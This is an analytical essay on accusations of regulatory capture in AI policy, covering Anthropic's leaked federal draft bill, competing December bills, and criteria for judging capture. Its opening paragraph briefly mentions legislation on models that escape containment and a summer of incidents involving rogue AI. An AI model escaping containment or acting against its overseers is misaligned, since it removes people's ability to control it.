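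Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, with good provisions on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. But he thought its weaknesses mattered more, especially after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI.

The draft's override of state disclosure laws is weak evidence that Anthropic was putting its own interests first, because a bipartisan bill would have overridden the same laws. The draft's loose rules for evaluators and its obstacles to blocking a model are better evidence, since they departed from both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework.

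### Did the draft serve Anthropic or guard against abuse?

Hashim wrote that the draft read like Anthropic's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". He attributed this to the company's experience with a capricious government. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, although he took the danger of political abuse seriously.

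The Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force Anthropic's two best models offline, so the company had good reason to fear the department and would naturally want a judge to approve the next shutdown. People with no stake in Anthropic might want that too, because a president could block one company's models and approve a friend's. Requiring court approval can therefore serve both the public and the company. But that argument doesn't explain the self-certified evaluators, which don't protect the public from a vindictive official.

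Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics a few days after the leak, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He said the company would revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

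He promised only more discussion of the power to block a model. He said the power was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that officials never did. He wanted courts to act on dangerous models as quickly as they can on urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals.

Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison supports the critics. Under American workplace safety law, officials can ask a court for a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He similarly wanted the government to take an AI model down first and the company to then quickly challenge the decision in court. He added that the evaluator might be the government's only observer inside the company, which makes it more worrying that the company picks the evaluator.

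Anthropic's own framework had proposed an emergency restriction that lapses unless a court upholds it. This would allow a fast response and still limit a vindictive official. Neither Cimino nor Amodei has explained why the draft didn't build on that proposal.

Cimino also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. But Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the government could have repeated what it did to Anthropic in June, and the draft protected the company less than its critics supposed.

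### Amodei's explanation

On 7 December Amodei gave a fuller account in a post on X, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He accepted responsibility for mistakes in the draft, saying that the company shouldn't have packaged it to look like a complete bill and that the draft's preemption was too broad. He said he hadn't read it because it was a quick attempt to put the framework into legal language, not a serious campaign to pass a law. He said he had, by contrast, spent many hours a day for several weeks on the text of SB 1047.

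His explanation is plausible, but it is somewhat at odds with what the company's spokesperson told Politico in October: "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." It also leaves open what the employees who wrote the draft intended. Careless drafting could explain the broad preemption, but it is a less convincing explanation for the court procedure, because Amodei still defends the general approach.

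Amodei argued that an agency with arbitrary power over releases never has to develop a rigorous process, so it may end up approving models too easily. An agency that must justify its decisions to a court may become stricter in practice. The history of capture gives him some support, since a Justice Department official once blamed the Civil Aeronautics Board's wide discretion for its favours to the airlines. But an agency that expects to lose in court may also bring fewer cases. The June framework had offered court enforcement as one option. The leaked bill required it and barred the judge from deferring to the department. Amodei's argument supports court enforcement, but it doesn't explain the ban on deference.

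### The bills of December

By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

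| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could block one | Effect on state frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, possibly with licences | Several options, through an agency or a court | Overrides them only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent auditors who must meet set standards | Fewer obstacles than in Anthropic's draft, according to Hashim | Overrides them |
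| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must prove an imminent risk in court | Overrides them and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, December | Independent verification organisations | Government power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
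| SAFE AI Act, December | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | Keeps stronger state laws |

The MONITOR Act would turn the Trump administration's informal approvals into a statutory licensing system. Of the three, it most resembles what Altman requested in 2023, and it raises the same worry about newcomers who can't afford to wait.

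The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues considered a very long wait given the pace of AI progress.

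None of the three would override stronger state laws, which weakens one defence of Anthropic's draft, Cimino's explanation that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation elsewhere. He may still have been right about the votes, since Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, hasn't formally joined the revised one, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Democrats will control both houses from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but they may still face resistance from the White House.

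Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the administration has feuded with Anthropic, its own demand for audits makes it harder to see such demands as a sign of capture by the company.

### Why critics called Anthropic both too strict and too weak

Sacks and Erick Erickson used the term "regulatory capture" for rules they considered too strict. Hashim and Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic's bill was too weak, wrote instead about the company's business interests. Their complaint resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, though the draft never became law, so it could at most have been an attempt at capture.

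These critics were partly looking at different provisions. People who think newcomers will struggle to comply worry about the mandatory audits, while people who think a leading company will release something dangerous worry about the limits on the government's power to block models. A cynical incumbent might want both provisions, because the audits would raise competitors' costs and the limits would protect its own products from officials. But Anthropic's thresholds exempt most of those competitors, which makes it hard to read the audits as an attempt to burden them.

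The critics also compared Anthropic's proposals with different alternatives. Sacks compared them with a market in which each company sets its own pace, and Hashim with the FRONTIER Act and the stronger state laws he expected soon. The same federal audit requirement can therefore be a new burden by Sacks's comparison and a step backwards by Hashim's.

Amodei believes neither side understood the company's strategy, which was to get the strongest law that could pass. He wrote that while working on SB 1047 he read public-choice economics, the field that includes Stigler's theory, to see whether the capture charge held up. He concluded that capture was real in some industries but that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made almost no sense.

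Other parts of Amodei's post support Sacks's case. Amodei said that Anthropic had written an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the sources for SB 53. He also said the law's passage had let the company promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company had played a key role in passing the Illinois bill. Sacks was wrong in October 2025 to call Anthropic principally responsible for the state bills, but the company has since become a more important force behind them. This shows that Anthropic has influenced states toward stricter rules, but not that those rules protect it from competitors.

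Amodei now promises to support mandatory audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and powers to delay or block unsafe models. He also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. The SAFE AI Act contains much of this, but it would let the commerce secretary block a model, apparently without first persuading a judge. Safety advocates' suspicion of Anthropic will be harder to sustain if the company backs the bill and asks only for a prompt appeal to a court, but if it tries to bring back the October procedure, they will have a second document to cite as evidence.

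## Who accuses whom, and which cases would count as capture

Between 2023 and December 2026, critics alleged regulatory capture, or something close to it, in seven disputes over AI rules. "Weakening" in the table means corrosive capture, whether or not the critic used the word "capture".

| Dispute | Accuser and politics | Accused | Rule | Capture alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's licensing proposal | Marc Andreessen, free-market investor | AI chief executives he didn't name | Federal licences for the most capable models | Entry barrier |
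| SB 1047 | The Heritage Foundation, conservative | "Big Tech" | California safety duties backed by lawsuits | Entry barrier |
| SB 1047 | Consumer Watchdog, consumer advocates | Anthropic | Amendments to the bill | Weakening |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | David Sacks, investor and Trump adviser | Anthropic | State disclosure laws | Entry barrier |
| European AI Act and code | Corporate Europe Observatory, campaigners against corporate influence | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others | Duties on general-purpose models | Weakening |
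| Federal preemption | Public Citizen, progressive | Large technology companies | Order against state AI laws | Weakening |
| Federal preemption | Reason, libertarian | Anthropic | State laws that preemption would have blocked | Entry barrier |
| Joint slowdown | Sacks and Erick Erickson, conservatives | Anthropic and its allies | Shared limits on the pace of development | Entry barrier, or cartel |
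| Anthropic's draft bill | Hashim and Mowshowitz, writers concerned with AI safety | Anthropic | Federal audits, with a narrow power to block models | Weakening |

Critics who trust markets mostly allege that AI safety laws create entry barriers, while progressives and AI safety advocates mostly allege that companies weaken the laws. There are exceptions. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican, thought preemption would free large technology companies to exploit children and artists. Gary Marcus, who wanted a federal AI agency, feared a law that would only keep out small companies.

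On the most extreme views, almost any rule would be open to the charge. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as Yandle's Baptists and discusses their warnings under the heading "AI Technopanics". In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) propose an explicitly anti-capitalist approach that would put technological infrastructure under democratic control. None of the rules in the seven disputes would do that, so by their standard all of them fall short, including the ones the companies fought.

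Some critics on both sides, including the conservative Timothy Carney and the progressive Timothy Noah, object to AI companies writing their own rules at all. *AI needs guardrails not industry self rule*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why policymakers should treat AI companies as the default guardians of the public interest when the companies' own safety standards have caused dissent among their staff. This objection doesn't depend on whether a rule is too strict or too weak, and it can be right about the process even when the rule is good.

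### What policy experts feared in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts what capture of American AI policy would look like. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

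Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three were sceptical. One said developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. The leading developers have since done so. The other said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This point has held up better, since most estimates of compliance costs are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model.

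Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. They also had no shared baseline for judging capture, because they named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards certain problems and remedies, came up in 15 interviews. A company can do this by warning about a race with China, or by publishing a safety policy that legislators then use as a template. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in ten, and "information management", in which a company withholds facts or releases only flattering ones, came up in nine. One interviewee cited OpenAI disclosing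 less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The status of technology executives, whom politicians like to be close to, and influence over the news media each came up in seven.

These numbers show which channels experts had noticed but don't measure how much any channel changed policy. Birhane and colleagues later counted 249 instances in news articles, and that count has the same weakness. Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they interviewed them before any law on general-purpose AI was in force in the United States or Europe. Only four interviewees thought donations were already an important channel, though more of them would probably say so after the campaign spending of 2026.

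### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the potential for capture in AI safety is enormous and that few people have described the danger in detail. Metcalf uses "capture" to mean that powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson, citing the article, lists three features that make AI vulnerable to capture: it changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

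These are good reasons to expect companies to try, but they don't show which kind of capture to expect. A company that knows more than its regulator can exaggerate a danger to get a strict rule, or play it down to get a weak one. And the few companies with most of the resources often disagree, as they did over SB 1047. Metcalf also reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient.

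Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety research itself could lead to weak rules. AI companies publish policies promising extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises, but also call the science of testing too immature for detailed laws. Governments then prioritize more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific, and binding rules keep getting delayed. Yew and Judge's evidence includes Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

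The companies' two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to make a company cautious but too unreliable to justify a fine. The claims would become suspicious if a company kept calling the science immature however much it improved. Anthropic's record on this since 2024 is mixed. It called for mandatory outside evaluation in June 2026, but the bill it drafted that autumn set no standards for the evaluators. Yew and Judge show how a company could use safety research to put off regulation, but not how often companies do so. They don't argue that safety techniques are ineffective.

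If companies influence officials by flooding them with technical evidence, some of that evidence should appear in their public comments on proposed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract citations from the remaining 2,664.

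Businesses cited less evidence than every group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

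But companies have other ways to reach officials, and one that can explain its views in a private meeting has less need to cite sources in a public comment. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to regulation. And most of the seven disputes were about bills, which don't go through this comment process.

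### Criteria that outsiders can check

Carpenter and Moss's standard depends partly on what a company knew and intended. Outsiders can rarely observe that, but they can ask:

- Who drafted the text?
- Which costly duties did the company accept, and which did it get removed?
- Whom does the threshold cover?
- Who chooses and pays the evaluators?
- Does the company remain liable for harm?
- Do independent experts support the rule?
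- What evidence would change the accuser's mind?

If a company drafts a rule, that is evidence that it acted to shape the rule, though the rule may still be good. Anthropic wrote the entire leaked federal bill, and SB 53 drew partly on an earlier Anthropic draft. Legislators also granted many of the company's requests on SB 1047. In Europe, the experts drafting the code made a change very close to one that Google and Microsoft had requested. There is less to compare in the other disputes, because Altman and Amodei described what they wanted but didn't publish a bill, and critics of the preemption order have pointed to industry lobbying rather than a company's draft.

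The removal of a costly duty is stronger evidence, because it can show both what the industry wanted and how the policy changed. European lawmakers removed many of the duties companies had opposed. California legislators dropped audits from SB 53 after business groups objected to the bill, and Anthropic persuaded them to remove most of SB 1047's penalties for carelessness before any catastrophe had occurred. A company that wanted an entry barrier would ask for duties it could bear and its competitors couldn't. The licence Altman proposed fits that description best, but he opposed such a requirement two years later.

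Weakening a rule can be worse than having no rule. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study laws that distinguish between companies that develop a base model and companies that adapt it for a particular use. If lawmakers design the minimum safety requirements badly, the developer may invest less in safety and rely on the work the law demands from downstream companies, lowering overall safety.

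Aleph Alpha wanted Europe's AI Act to regulate applications but not models. In the situation Laufer and colleagues describe, exempting models could be strong capture, leaving the public worse off than with no law. The final Act did put some duties on model developers, but we can't tell from theory alone whether those duties are enough.

Thresholds are the best evidence against most of the entry-barrier charges. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and most duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall only on companies with large revenues. Altman's threshold was vague enough that it might have reached smaller companies later, and Amodei hasn't said how limits on the pace of development would treat a company trying to catch up. The charge is therefore still plausible against Altman's licence and Amodei's slowdown. It is also plausible against any of these rules as they apply to open-weight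 developers whose models are powerful enough to be covered.

Evaluators are least independent when developers choose and pay them. SB 1047 would have let developers hire their own auditors, and Anthropic's draft bill would have let evaluators certify their own qualifications. METR accepts no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require outside evaluation. The European code requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Under OpenAI's federal proposal, each developer would hire its own auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* rates this proposal weaker on this point than Anthropic's proposal and the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Fathom campaigns for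 government-licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in the comparison.

One test for capture is whether companies remain liable for harm their products cause. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely more on liability, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to escape it. A law that reduced liability in return for a certificate would be a clearer warning sign. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a state-accredited private organisation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that similar proposals are likely to return.

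Support from independent experts suggests that a rule has a public justification, and their opposition to a change suggests that the change may lack one. California's expert group had emphasised independent evaluation before legislators dropped the audits from SB 53, which makes that cut more suspicious. Experts disagreed about licensing in 2023. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's collection opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies, which supports the critics of a legal cartel but doesn't rule out every form of coordination. Independent experts are scarce in AI because many researchers rely on companies for money or computing power.

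Finally, an accuser should be able to say what would count against the charge. Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic could answer him by changing particular clauses, and it promised to change some. Corporate Europe Observatory uses the European Parliament's 2023 text as its standard for the public interest, which critics can at least dispute. Sacks kept alleging capture even after he acknowledged that Anthropic's motive might be ideological. It is hard to know what Anthropic could do to change his mind, short of opposing regulation.

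| Dispute | Established | Missing | Unknowable before enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing proposal | OpenAI asked for licences | Evidence that it wanted to keep competitors out | Which companies a regulator would have refused |
| SB 1047 | Legislators met many of Anthropic's requests, and most large developers opposed the bill | Evidence that Anthropic thought its changes harmful, or that lobbying decided the veto | Whether developers would have stopped releasing open models |
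| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Start-ups are mostly exempt, and legislators cut audits and penalties | Who asked for each cut, and why | Whether officials will be lenient with large developers |
| European AI Act and code | Companies asked for lighter duties and got many of them | Evidence that the lost duties were worth their cost, and that companies knew it | How strictly officials will apply the remaining duties |
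| Preemption and model releases | Companies lobbied for preemption, and the president ordered steps towards it | A defensible account of which mix of state and federal law serves the public | Whether secret reviews will favour some companies |
| Joint slowdown | Amodei asked for government help with an agreement among competitors | The terms of the limits | Whether companies would spend the extra time on safety |
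| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic wrote a bill weaker than its own framework | The reasons for the weaker clauses | How readily judges would block a model |

None of the seven cases meets the whole standard. The European case comes closest, because campaigners obtained the companies' requests and can compare them with successive texts. The preemption case also has a clear request followed by government action, but Congress refused to pass preemption and the order can't repeal a state law. The strongest entry-barrier case is probably the licence proposed in 2023, since waiting for approval can hurt a newcomer, but it was never created. A message in which an executive admitted that a rule was bad for the public but useful to the company would change the assessment of any of these cases.

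### Sincere companies and interested accusers

Sincere belief and commercial gain often go together in AI because the belief can produce the gain. A company whose founders fear advanced AI will hire safety staff and write safety policies early, so a law requiring those things gives it an advantage. That advantage is weak evidence about whether its founders are sincere. Commercial interest can also shape belief, since an executive whose company would profit from a rule may find the arguments for it unusually convincing.

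Outside experts can be sincere and still increase a company's influence. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people who already agree with them. Officials then hear the companies' side more often, even if no expert changed their mind for money.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, recommends giving people who act on principle more credit for sincerity. That is reasonable, but most of us see principle more easily in people we agree with, so it is more useful to look at what a company does when its stated beliefs and its profits conflict. Anthropic asked California for a power to exempt more models from SB 1047, which could only have helped its competitors. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped supporting licences as its models approached the dangers Altman had wanted licences to address.

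How much sincerity matters depends on the definition of capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They don't require the industry to know it is doing harm, so Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 were capture if they made the public less safe, even if Anthropic sincerely thought they were improvements. Under Carpenter and Moss's narrower definition, changes made with that sincere belief would not be capture. The narrower definition is fairer for deciding whether to blame a company. The broader one is more useful to a legislator who wants to repair a law, because a bad clause does the same damage whatever its author believed. But a critic who relies on the broader definition shouldn't also imply bad faith.

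Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusers, especially companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. Self-interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't refute it. Competitors often notice a barrier first because it would stop them. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong about how many models SB 1047 would cover but right that the draft set no minimum cost for modifying one. The firm had the same financial interest in both claims, so readers had to check the bill to tell which was right. An accuser's interest matters more when nobody can check the claim, as with the investor Gavin Baker's second-hand report of Amodei's ambitions.

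### Safeguards

Wei and colleagues recommend using money from outside the industry to pay for AI expertise in government, universities, think tanks and auditing firms. An agency with its own experts can test a company's claims instead of relying on them. But public budgets depend on politicians whom the companies lobby, and private donors can have stakes of their own, as the dispute over METR's funding showed. New York's compulsory charge on large developers is an alternative to both public budgets and private donations.

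Most interviewees doubted that transparency about lobbying would be enough. One thought the most important stage might be before officials have drafted anything, because early decisions about how to frame the problem shape the eventual law. Giving consumer groups and independent researchers access at that stage would help counter agenda-setting, but it would also slow policymaking.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose competition among private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as high confidence that terrorists couldn't use a model to help make a biological weapon, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they wouldn't compete by lowering safety standards, because the government would revoke the licence of any regulator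 that failed to achieve the required results. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose speech Sacks attacked, has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They cite the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Competition among private regulators also requires enough customers, and there are few frontier developers. If a regulator had two clients paying equal fees, losing one would halve its income, so either client could put pressure on it.

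The carbon offset market has a similar problem, because companies that run offset projects choose and pay their own auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) warns about conflicted auditors approving inflated credits and recommends an independent system for assigning auditors. Anthropic's June framework included a comparable idea, but its October draft didn't.

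LawAI objects to private verifiers for the same reason and would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to examine a developer carefully. That incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the insurer could pay. Insurance might also make it harder for new companies to enter the market if insurers charged them much more for having no safety record. Connecticut is piloting the verifier model with up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help a company in court without protecting it completely.

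How a government rewards private regulators also affects how well they work. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and developers see that decision before choosing whether to be careful. They found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe developers can backfire.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose good tests cost a regulator $1 million per developer and catch a careless one 60% of the time, and the government pays the regulator $3 million for each catch. While developers are careless, the regulator earns an average of $1.8 million per developer, a profit of $800,000. But the developers notice the good tests and become careful. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses $1 million per developer, so it stops testing. The developers become careless again.

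Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With the same figures, a regulator that invests in good tests and has a careful client keeps $2 million of its $3 million payment. A regulator that skips the tests saves $1 million, but its client becomes careless, and the regulator loses the whole payment if the government discovers what it missed. Skipping the tests is more profitable unless the government discovers more than a third of these failures. To do that, officials would need their own experts and access to the models, even though a lack of government expertise was one of the main reasons for hiring private regulators.
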